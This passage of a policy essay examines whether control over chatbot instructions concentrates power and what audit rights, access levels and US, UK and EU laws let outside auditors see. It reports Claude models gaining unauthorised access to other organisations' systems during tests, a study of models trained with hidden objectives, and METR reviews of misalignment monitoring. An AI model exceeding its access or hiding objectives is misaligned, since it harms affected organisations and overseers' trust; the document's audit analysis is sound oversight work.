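Open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download, further weaken the case that control over instructions concentrates power. Once an agency has its own copy, the provider cannot edit that copy. Lu and colleagues describe how governments have begun to build or adapt their own models, such as Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues regard open models as a real counterweight that social media never had, but see three limits. The chips needed to run them still come from few suppliers. Agencies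 tend to choose large providers, which offer support and guarantees. Somebody also still has to decide whose values the adapted model should follow.

The last limit matters most for people who use public services. When an agency runs an open model, control over the instructions moves from the provider to the agency. Competition between Google and Mistral does not help a claimant if the only office that pays the heating allowance can still rewrite its chatbot's prompt in secret.

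Users' ability to leave weakens the case that control over instructions amounts to concentrated power, because the threat of losing them is a check. It is probably people's best protection against a consumer chatbot, since trying another one takes seconds and costs nothing. But people leave when they notice something wrong, so they will abandon a chatbot that rants about politics sooner than one that omits an exception they have never heard of. Institutions find it harder to leave than individuals do. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a customer may have adapted its data, procedures, security and employees' skills to one supplier.

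Some models might also refuse to follow a bad instruction, or reveal it. If they did so reliably, this would undermine the premises that instructions shape answers and that nobody can refuse. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately, and compares this to past refusals by soldiers and officials. Grok gave users its February 2025 prompt when they asked for it. America.gov's chatbot contradicted the president on the day he launched it.

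This protection works against crude orders. A model may well refuse to tell voters from one party the wrong election date, but it has little reason to refuse an instruction to keep answers short, like the one in the heating allowance example. A clerk given the same instruction would meet the claimants again and might work out how it affected them, whereas a chatbot usually handles each conversation separately. The company that trained the model can also train the next version to follow orders that this one refuses.

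### Older power and wider expertise

Sceptics can fairly question whether control over AI instructions concentrates power in a new way. The BBC had a legal monopoly on British television until 1955 and on radio until 1973. Ministers have always been able to send one circular to every office in the country, and ordinary software already sets the thresholds in many benefit systems. A chatbot that a few per cent of people consult about elections has little influence compared with a state broadcaster in a country with no other channels.

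This objection questions whether the power is greater or less checked than what came before, without disputing the premises about AI. The sceptics are mostly right about reach, but their case is weaker on checks. Everyone who watched the BBC news saw the same programme, so newspapers and politicians could argue about it the next day. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that conversations with AI are private and offer no common text to dispute. A circular also goes to hundreds of offices, and any recipient can hand it to a reporter. Laws on broadcasting and official records took decades to develop around these older forms of power.

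Nor does the new power replace the old. A minister who can edit a chatbot still has the circular.

A more hopeful objection is that AI spreads power by giving ordinary people expertise they could not otherwise afford. A tenant can ask a chatbot to explain a lease, find the relevant law and draft a complaint. This, too, weakens the conclusion, because people who understand their rights are better able to check those in authority. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that AI strengthens whoever uses it, so it can spread power or concentrate it. They are comfortable with judges each choosing their own AI tools, but worry about one company's product becoming dominant across the courts.

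Whether control over instructions amounts to concentrated power depends on how many different models people use. A thousand tenants who use the same chatbot in effect share one adviser. If it is instructed to discourage users from going to court, all of them get that advice.

Easily available expertise can also overload the institutions it is meant to check. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how AI lets anyone produce large numbers of plausible complaints, appeals and comments. An agency that receives ten times as many appeals with the same staff may use AI to sort them, in which case whoever edits the sorting system's instructions affects which appeals a person reads. Or it may make appeals harder to file, which hurts people with the least time and education most. Still, a claimant who can write a good appeal is better off than one who cannot, at least until the queue grows too long.

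### Four conditions for private power

Marciniak writes that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights. The danger is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. These conditions make it possible to apply the argument without treating every large company as a threat. He had technology companies in mind, but the conditions apply equally well to public agencies and arbitrators.

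| System | Important? | Hard to replace? | Opaque? | Without effective review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as a source of news | To a minority | No | Largely | Yes |
| America.gov today, giving information | Somewhat | No, since the official pages remain | Largely | Yes, for a wrong answer |
| America.gov, if it became the only practical way to apply | Yes | Yes | Largely, unless the government publishes more | In part, since people could still appeal against a formal refusal |
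| The AAA's AI arbitrator | To the parties | Only once they have agreed to use it | Largely | Mostly, since awards seldom allow an appeal |
| An online marketplace's dispute software | To sellers who live on their sales | Often | Largely | Often |

The marketplace comes closest to meeting all four conditions, although it attracts the least public concern and may not use a language model. ChatGPT reaches far more people than the AAA's arbitrator, but its users can leave at any time, while a builder who has agreed to arbitration cannot.

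America.gov would move from the second row to the third if agencies closed the offices and phone lines that people now use instead, even if its instructions stayed the same.

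## What a right to audit is and what each kind of access reveals

An audit right gives a body independent of an AI system's provider and deployer the enforceable power to inspect the system and its records without their consent. It would help with two of the conditions that make power over a service dangerous, opacity and the lack of effective review, but it would not make the service easier to replace.

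### The six elements

Six questions settle how much an audit right is worth in practice.

1. Who holds it? The holder needs a budget and leadership that the audited organisation does not control. An agency's internal audit team reports to the head of the agency, so it is not independent in this sense.
2. What may the holder inspect? A right to see "the algorithm" is too vague, because an agency could hand over the model's documentation and keep back the system prompt.
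3. When may the holder use it? Some auditors can start whenever they choose, while others have to wait for a complaint or a fixed date.
4. Can the holder enforce it? Somebody must be able to order a reluctant organisation to open its files, and to punish staff who give false answers.
5. What may the holder publish?
6. What follows from a bad finding? The organisation might have to correct the instructions, tell the people who got wrong answers or reopen their cases.

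By definition, an audit right requires independence and enforcement. The other elements determine how strong the right is. For example, a body that can inspect everything but publish nothing has an audit right, but voters learn little from it.

An auditor who can act only on complaints may never start an audit, because a government that hides its failures looks the same from outside as one that has none. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared ten countries between 2016 and 2024. When a country improved its online government services, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there the following year. Better services may fail less, or agencies may have become better at dealing with failures out of public view. Niu says the data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and ten countries are too few for a firm result.

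### Arrangements that resemble an audit right

Under voluntary transparency, an organisation publishes what it chooses. Anthropic's archive of system prompts is useful, but Anthropic decides what goes into it. When xAI apparently stopped updating its collection, readers could not make it continue.

A right to an explanation lets a person affected by a decision, such as someone refused the heating allowance, ask why it was made. But the agency writes the explanation, and the claimant cannot compare her case with others, so she would miss a slant that shows only across many cases.

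Companies also commission audits of themselves. The company then picks the auditor, agrees the questions and usually decides what happens to the report. This control is a bigger problem than payment. Listed companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but the law requires those audits and sets out what they must cover, so a company can't drop an awkward question from the contract.

A company can also invite evaluators in and give them deeper access than any of these. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company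 equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still make METR remove certain sensitive findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic.

All of this depends on the company's consent. A company that expected bad results could decline to invite anyone.

### Questions and answers only

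Black-box access lets an auditor only put questions to a system and read its answers. The researchers who tested chatbots on the midterm elections worked this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model but argues that an audit needs at least this much, because the answers are concrete evidence of how the system behaves.

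An auditor who can only question the system can, with enough questions, find wrong answers, unequal treatment of two groups and changes over time, but cannot learn who caused a change or why. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that the auditor sees only the combined result of all the system's parts. If a filter blocks a reply, the auditor can't find out what the model had written, so a bad filter may make a good model look bad.

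The deployer may also recognise the tester. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Millions of these cars were sold. Similarly, a deployer who knew which account belonged to the auditor could give that account a clean version of the prompt. Auditors can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts and several people.

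### Standing instructions and the change log

Suppose that on 3 February the heating allowance agency adds a line to its chatbot's prompt: "If the user mentions a hospital stay, give only the main deadline." One question in 1,000 mentions a hospital stay.

An auditor with black-box access asks questions drawn at random from those the public asks. Each question has a 99.9% chance of missing the new line, so the chance that *n* questions all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. The auditor needs to ask at least 2,995 questions to bring that chance below 5%.

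| Share of questions that the instruction affects | Random questions needed for a 95% chance of meeting it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

An auditor who gets an affected answer may still not notice anything wrong. "The last day to claim is 31 January" looks right to anyone who has not read the page on late claims. If the auditor spots the problem only half the time, the number of questions needed rises to 5,990. Even then, one odd answer among thousands looks like an ordinary mistake. An auditor who suspected hospital cases could ask only about those and would see the effect almost at once, but few people would guess the right subject.

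An auditor with the change log can compare the versions of 2 and 3 February. Ordinary text-comparison software immediately marks the new line, even if it rarely applies. The log also records who added the line, who approved it, and why.

An instruction's wording does not always reveal its effect, as with the contractor's line about keeping answers short, so the auditor needs to run both versions as well as read them. Asking each version fifty questions about hospital stays would be plenty to detect an effect as large as the one in this example.

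### When the log is incomplete

The comparison reveals an edit only if the log contains it. An engineer may have changed the running copy directly, or the provider may add text that the deployer has never seen, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. The log may also cover the prompt but omit filters, stored answers and search settings, any of which can mislead a claimant as badly as a changed prompt. In these cases, the auditor compares two identical texts, finds no change and may become more confident in the system.

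The more likely a log is to record an edit that somebody wants to hide, the more a clean log should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that there is a hidden instruction. If the log would record nine in ten such instructions, finding none lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If it would record only half, the suspicion is still about 5%. Anyone who hides an instruction from the public has reason to keep it out of the log too, so a log that records 99% of routine edits might record none of the hidden ones. In that case, a clean log should leave the suspicion at 10%.

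An auditor can test a log by arriving unannounced, copying the prompt from the running system and comparing it with the latest logged version. The agency can also include in each log entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting an entry creates a mismatch. This doesn't detect edits to the prompt that nobody logged.

The auditor can also take old questions from the usage records and run them through the logged version with the same model and documents. Suppose the logged version mentions the exception in 45 of 50 replies about hospital stays, but the original replies to the public mentioned it in only 3 of 50. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, so something outside the log was shaping the answers.

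### Proving which version is running

An unannounced visit shows what was running on one day, but cryptographers are working on proofs that could accompany every reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot check which model answered them. A routing service might have substituted another model to save money, or an attacker might have altered the text in transit.

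Anthropic built a prototype, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, a file that ties it to one exact set of model weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider then produces a proof that those weights generated it, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof.

The method works on a large model but still needs a lot of computing. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. The commitment took about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) took about 17 seconds. But the system needed about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times under the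 heaviest load. The team does not promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its working code all match.

A provider could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of answers, which the auditor would pick after the provider had sent them. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computing bill. But if somebody had swapped the model for only one answer in 1,000, the provider would have to send about three million answers before the auditor had a 95% chance of picking a swapped one.

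Knowing which model answered does not tell an auditor which prompt it received. For that, the deployer would also have to commit to the text of the prompt, and each proof would have to establish that the model received that text. The auditor would still need to read the prompt, because a slanted one could also pass this check.

Special chips offer a check that needs far fewer resources and can include the prompt. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Apple has used this approach since 2024 for servers that run some of its AI features. Its phones send data to a server only if the server's software appears in a public log. Users have to trust the chip's maker, and the protection is not perfect. In 2025 academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel's protected hardware with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

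### Usage records

Usage records are the stored questions and answers, with the time of each and ideally the version of the system that produced the answer. They let an auditor examine the answers the public received instead of inventing test questions. If the heating agency's chatbot answers a million questions a year, a line in its instructions that affects one answer in 1,000 leaves about 1,000 affected conversations in the records, and the auditor can see on which day the replies stopped mentioning the exception. Records are also the best way to find an instruction that applies only to certain users, because a tester with a new account would never trigger it. If users signed in, the agency could also trace the people who lost money.

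Conversation records do not show why the answers changed, and they contain nothing about people who gave up before asking. Auditors also need the records to have been saved, and America.gov promises not to save conversations. That promise protects privacy, because people tell benefits chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and an auditor who read those conversations would learn about them too.

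An organisation can miss things even when it searches its own records in good faith. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, connected to the internet by mistake, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a set of these, which included a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

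Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity. An auditor who had accepted the original 141,000 as the full set would have reported three incidents. Auditors therefore need to know how the organisation selected the records it hands over, and to be able to draw their own sample from all its records.

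### Documents the system left out

A chatbot that searches documents before answering can mislead people when its search misses a relevant document. For example, a new search weighting kept the heating agency's chatbot from finding the page on late claims.

Niu proposes a right to audit "negative provenance", a record of what the system left out. For each important answer, the system would store a bundle of evidence containing three lists.

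- documents that reached the model
- documents that the search found but then excluded, for example because they ranked too low
- passages that the system cut because there was no room for them.

A legal research tool could record each excluded document's jurisdiction, year, subject and relevance scores without reproducing it in full, and add a standard code for why it was excluded, such as redundancy or age. The bundle would also list the version of the document collection and the settings in use. For benefit decisions, Niu suggests a similar bundle listing facts about the claimant that the system retrieved but ignored or gave less weight.

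With such bundles, an auditor could count how often each kind of document is excluded. If the late-claims page was excluded for 900 of 1,000 questions about hospital stays, each time with the code for age, the auditor would have found the cause without seeing the model's weights.

The bundles would also have gaps. None of their lists would include pages that the search never found. They would also omit pages that an official had taken down, so the auditor would need to compare versions of the collection as well. The system assigns the reason codes itself, so somebody who wrote a rule to bury a page could have the page labelled redundant. A bundle would also list a document as used if the model received it but ignored it.

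### Model internals

Some misconduct happens in training and leaves no trace in a prompt or log. Finding it may require white-box access, Casper and colleagues' term for access to the model's weights and internal activity. With it, an auditor can search systematically for questions that trigger bad behaviour, look for signs of what the model has learned, and train a copy further to see whether a hidden ability appears.

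In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only question the model, and it failed. Because the successful teams could search the training data, the result supports giving auditors access to that data at least as much as access to the weights.

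Weights contain nothing about the deployer's prompt, filters or documents, so they would not explain most of the ways the heating agency's chatbot could mislead a claimant. They are also the provider's most valuable secret, since anyone who copies them has the model. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to limit the risk of copying, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or run their tests through an interface that doesn't give them the weights. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation and the results of internal tests, which can help an auditor decide where to look.

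### Staff interviews

Records often leave out the real reason for a change. A log entry may give the reason as "shorten answers" when a manager had asked for fewer late claims. Interviews can reveal a spoken order, an overruled objection, or a way to change the system without logging it. It is worth asking every engineer how they would change an answer without leaving a record.

Staff can't describe an edit they never knew about, and some will protect a manager or themselves. Officials misled the Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt. An auditor can interview people separately, including former staff, and check what they say against the records.

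An auditor also needs the staff's own answers, not just the organisation's summary of them. When Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way, it relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, and criticised the survey's small sample and question framing. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence that had appeared since.

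### What METR could conclude as an invited reviewer

Later in 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Its eight supporting claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

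The METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of this report, which is fuller than the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

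A reviewer who reads only the company's own account can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the public version makes the company look better than the private one. But the reviewer is unlikely to find an incident that the company overlooked or chose to omit, because that requires the underlying records.

In November METR published two assessments based on much greater access, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most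 informative for this assessment, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

METR knew far more in November than in October, but its readers could check less of the evidence. Anthropic's reason may be a good one when the evidence describes research methods that competitors would copy. It would be much weaker for a benefits chatbot, because an auditor could quote the line about hospital stays in full without helping anyone build a rival model.

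## What existing law lets outside auditors see

METR saw Anthropic's records with Anthropic's permission. Several public bodies have the legal power to inspect records without permission. They can see a good deal of what government agencies do with AI, but much less of what the companies behind the models do. Most of these powers predate language models, so it is often unclear whether they cover a system prompt.

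### The Government Accountability Office and federal agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the supreme audit institution of the United States, meaning its independent public auditor. It works for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them.

Suppose a U.S. agency paid the heating allowance, and someone had added the line that hides the late-claims exception. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires every agency to give the GAO the information the GAO requires about the agency's activities, and lets the GAO inspect the agency's records to get it. Those records would include the system prompt and any change log. The GAO can begin an evaluation on its own initiative, and must begin one if either house of Congress or the relevant committee asks.

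If the agency refused to show its prompt, the GAO could write to the agency's head, who would have 20 days to respond. The GAO could then report the refusal to the president and Congress, and sue after another 20 days. A court could punish anyone who ignored its order.

The GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, or for records that another statute specifically keeps from it. The president or the White House budget director can also block a suit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. They can do this only for records that freedom of information law already protects as internal deliberations or law enforcement material. The certificate must also explain the reasons in full, which would be hard to do for a line about hospital stays.

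The GAO has rarely gone to court. In 2002 it lost *Walker v. Cheney*, a suit for records of the vice president's energy task force, because the judge ruled that the Comptroller General had no standing to sue. Congress responded in 2017 by expressly authorising such suits and directing courts to recognise that authority. A dispute over the National Design Studio, the White House team that built America.gov, might still raise similar questions. The General Services Administration, which operates the site, would be easier to sue.

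The GAO publishes most of its reports, but it must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency itself must. It may not withhold information from Congress. It has a real right to audit agencies, but it can only recommend, not order, that an agency restore the exception and trace the people who lost money.

Britain's National Audit Office has similar powers. The National Audit Act 1983 entitles it to the documents it reasonably needs from government departments, so it could read the unpublished prompts of GOV.UK Chat. It may examine how well a department uses its resources, but may not question the merits of the department's policy objectives.

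### Whether a vendor's prompt is a "directly pertinent" record

The GAO can subpoena a company only for records that a law or the company's own agreement already entitles the GAO to see. For commercial products, a standard contract clause gives the GAO this right. The clause's current wording, in the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2025), covers the contractor's "directly pertinent records involving transactions related to this contract". The right lasts until three years after the final payment.

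The clause applies only to contracts that an agency awarded without sealed bids and that exceed a threshold, now $350,000. *FAR Overhaul*, the new federal purchasing rules, bars agencies from rewording the clause, although an agency head can waive it under the rules on foreign purchases. According to the law firm Schwabe, the new text is an interim measure that the government is turning into formal regulations.

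Contract size could matter because AI companies have offered agencies very low prices. In 2025, for example, Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. A separate contract at that price would not include the clause, but an order under a larger existing contract might.

The leading case on the clause's wording is *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983). In 1974 the GAO demanded cost records from Merck, a drug company that had sold medicines to the government at fixed prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that "directly pertinent" requires a close connection between the type of record and the particular contract. The GAO could therefore see what Merck spent on making and delivering the medicines, but not what it spent on research, marketing or general administration. A congressman had added the word "directly" in 1951 to limit "snooping".

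Applied to a chatbot, the ruling would probably give different answers for different records.

| Record | Could the GAO get it from the company? |
|---|---|
| Prompt that a contractor wrote for the agency's chatbot | Probably, since the text exists only because of the contract |
| Text that the provider adds to every customer's system | Uncertain |
| Provider's emails about changes to that shared text | Probably only if they concern the agency's service |
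| Records of how the provider trained the model | Probably not, since they resemble Merck's research |

The shared text is the hardest case. A provider could argue that it wrote the text for all its customers, and that the Court wanted to protect business unrelated to the government's contract. The GAO could reply that the text shapes every answer the government pays for, so it is more like an ingredient of the medicine than the research behind it.

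The provider could also argue that the Merck case concerned prices, which a system prompt does little to explain. But the Court recognised that Congress had also wanted the GAO to detect fraud and waste, and a chatbot that gives claimants the wrong deadline arguably wastes public money. The Court also let the GAO see the cost records even though the GAO wanted them partly to study the drug industry and satisfy individual members of Congress. The GAO would have a reasonable case, but a provider could keep it in court for years. Merck's case took almost nine years from the demand to the final ruling.

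Even if the GAO won, it might not get a change log, because the clause doesn't require a contractor to create or keep any record it would not otherwise have. The clause also gives the GAO no right to question the contractor's staff. The clause for other negotiated contracts lets the GAO interview current employees, according to the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit* (2025).

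The agency may not have the provider's text either. *FAR Overhaul* says agencies should generally not require sellers of commercial software to hand over technical information that the public does not normally get.

### Inspectors general

Most large federal agencies also have an inspector general, who investigates waste, fraud and abuse from inside the agency. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to all the agency's records and lets them choose their own investigations. They can also subpoena documents from companies, even without a contract clause that allows it. The inspector general of the General Services Administration could therefore demand the text that Google or xAI adds to America.gov, if an investigation of the agency's programme required it.

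Inspectors general report to the agency's head and to Congress, and publish most of their reports. Like the GAO, they can only recommend changes. Their main weakness is their lack of job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The president could fire an inspector general who was investigating whether the White House had ordered an edit to America.gov.

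### Federal records and AI prompts

An auditor can inspect only what an agency has kept. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, using AI does not in itself create a federal record. An official's question to a chatbot is likely to be a record if the agency saves it in its own systems and staff circulate it or use it for official business. A question that an official keeps only for "personal convenience" is not, an exception highlighted in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

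The guidance mostly covers what officials type, but it also lists code and models written by or for an agency as likely records. A system prompt that an agency wrote for its own chatbot fits this description fairly well. Text that stays on a company's platform may not fit, because the agency may never have received it.

It is less clear whether an agency must keep old versions of a prompt. The guidance lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next record in the series. If an agency destroyed old prompts on this basis, an auditor could not compare them with the current one.

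Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies which create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. A separate law on presidential records covers the president's own chatbot conversations. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for these conversations.

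### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. Requesters can publish whatever they get. This access is useful but falls short of a right to audit, because requesters receive only copies of what the agency finds and decides to release. They cannot test the agency's AI system, question staff or search the files themselves.

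Two exemptions are especially relevant to AI systems. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information, so an agency could use it to withhold a vendor's prompt or the documents vendors supply under the "woke AI" memo. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations. The federal housing department cited it when refusing to release AI prompts it had used in making policy, according to *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), a lawyer's article republished by the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition.

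State laws have sometimes produced more records. Two cities in Washington State released records showing that staff had used ChatGPT to write letters and policy documents, and the Texas transportation department released many of its employees' chatbot conversations. Colorado Springs, however, refused to release its mayor's conversations. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether such conversations are public.

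Exemption 5 seems to fit an official's exploratory questions better than it fits a system prompt. Courts have long held that agencies may not use it to hide their "working law", the rules they actually apply. A line that tells a chatbot which exceptions to mention is closer to a rule in force than to a draft. Someone requesting the prompt of an agency's own chatbot would therefore have a good argument against this exemption, though the agency might find another exemption to use.

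Delay may be a bigger obstacle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that people submitted a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one. At that speed, someone who asked in early October about a change to an AI system's answers about elections would wait until the following spring for a reply. Other countries' laws don't guarantee an answer either. When the Oversight Board requested information from 16 public bodies, none of them supplied it.

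### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

A current lawsuit tests whether this law can make public the US government's rules for reviewing advanced models. The White House says that on 1 August 2026 it finalised a voluntary framework for examining certain models before their release, but it has described the framework only in general terms. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

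Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August, along with the names of participating companies and the legal basis. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Its article *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government calls the framework voluntary, but without the text it is hard to tell how free companies are to refuse.

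According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the government produced 132 pages in mid-September, which revealed very little. The two sides then narrowed the request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the defendants, replied that it was withholding all 30 remaining records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives a breakdown of those records.

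| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, commercial secrets |

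The government may have good reasons to withhold some of this. The emails draw on companies' confidential customer lists, and a description of how officials test a model for dangerous abilities could help someone evade the tests. Withholding every sentence of a seven-page framework seems harder to justify. A judge can read the documents privately and decide whether the exemptions apply, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by early November.

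The case concerns rules for releasing models, not a chatbot's prompt, but an agency could rely on several of the same exemptions to keep a prompt secret. Protect Democracy has needed lawyers and several months just to get a list of the records it may not read. A second suit seeks records of how senior military officials use generative AI, according to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

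### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

On the day America.gov opened, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

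The companies hire the auditors. Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor could not enforce them in court if a company refused to cooperate. These are therefore the kind of audits that companies already commission, with political pressure to carry them out. That pressure may be considerable, since the same government buys the companies' products, but it depends on the administration staying interested.

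Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may have to agree on what to examine before they know the standards. Auditors could check a log of changes to standing instructions if the standards required one. But if the standards covered only dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, an auditor could approve a company whose chatbot had a secret political instruction.

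### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or reclaim them. They also include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems that alternative dispute resolution bodies use similarly. These bodies can include private arbitrators if their decisions have legal effects.

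The provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation, including a description of relevant changes over the system's life. This comes close to requiring a change log, although the provider judges which changes are relevant. The system must also log events automatically. An agency that counts as a provider because it built its own system has these duties too. Before deploying a high-risk system, a public body must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

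The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. Public authorities' existing systems have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the duties. They can demand a system's documentation and its training and testing data. They can also demand source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed. They can start an investigation themselves, order corrections and take a system off the market. Each country decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. Confidentiality rules limit what the authorities may publish.

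Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation that the Act requires when they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. These powers could help them investigate a benefits system that treated one group worse, but there will be little documentation to request until the duties to produce it begin.

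The Act has three gaps for the systems in public services and courts.

- A government chatbot that only gives information is normally not high-risk. It must tell people that they are dealing with AI, but its deployer owes the authorities no technical file.
- A provider can decide that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task and so escapes most of the duties. The Stuttgart court's assistant for sorting similar lawsuits might qualify. The authorities can challenge such a decision afterwards.
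- No outside body has to check most of these systems before use, because providers assess their own compliance. Market surveillance also may not interfere with courts' judicial work.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Evaluators can get access through an interface, the source code or other technical means. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

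The AI Office may evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for providers lists harmful manipulation as one such risk. The AI Office could therefore investigate a model that steered large numbers of people. It would find it harder to justify an evaluation over a line about hospital stays, partly because that line would be in an agency's prompt, outside the model.

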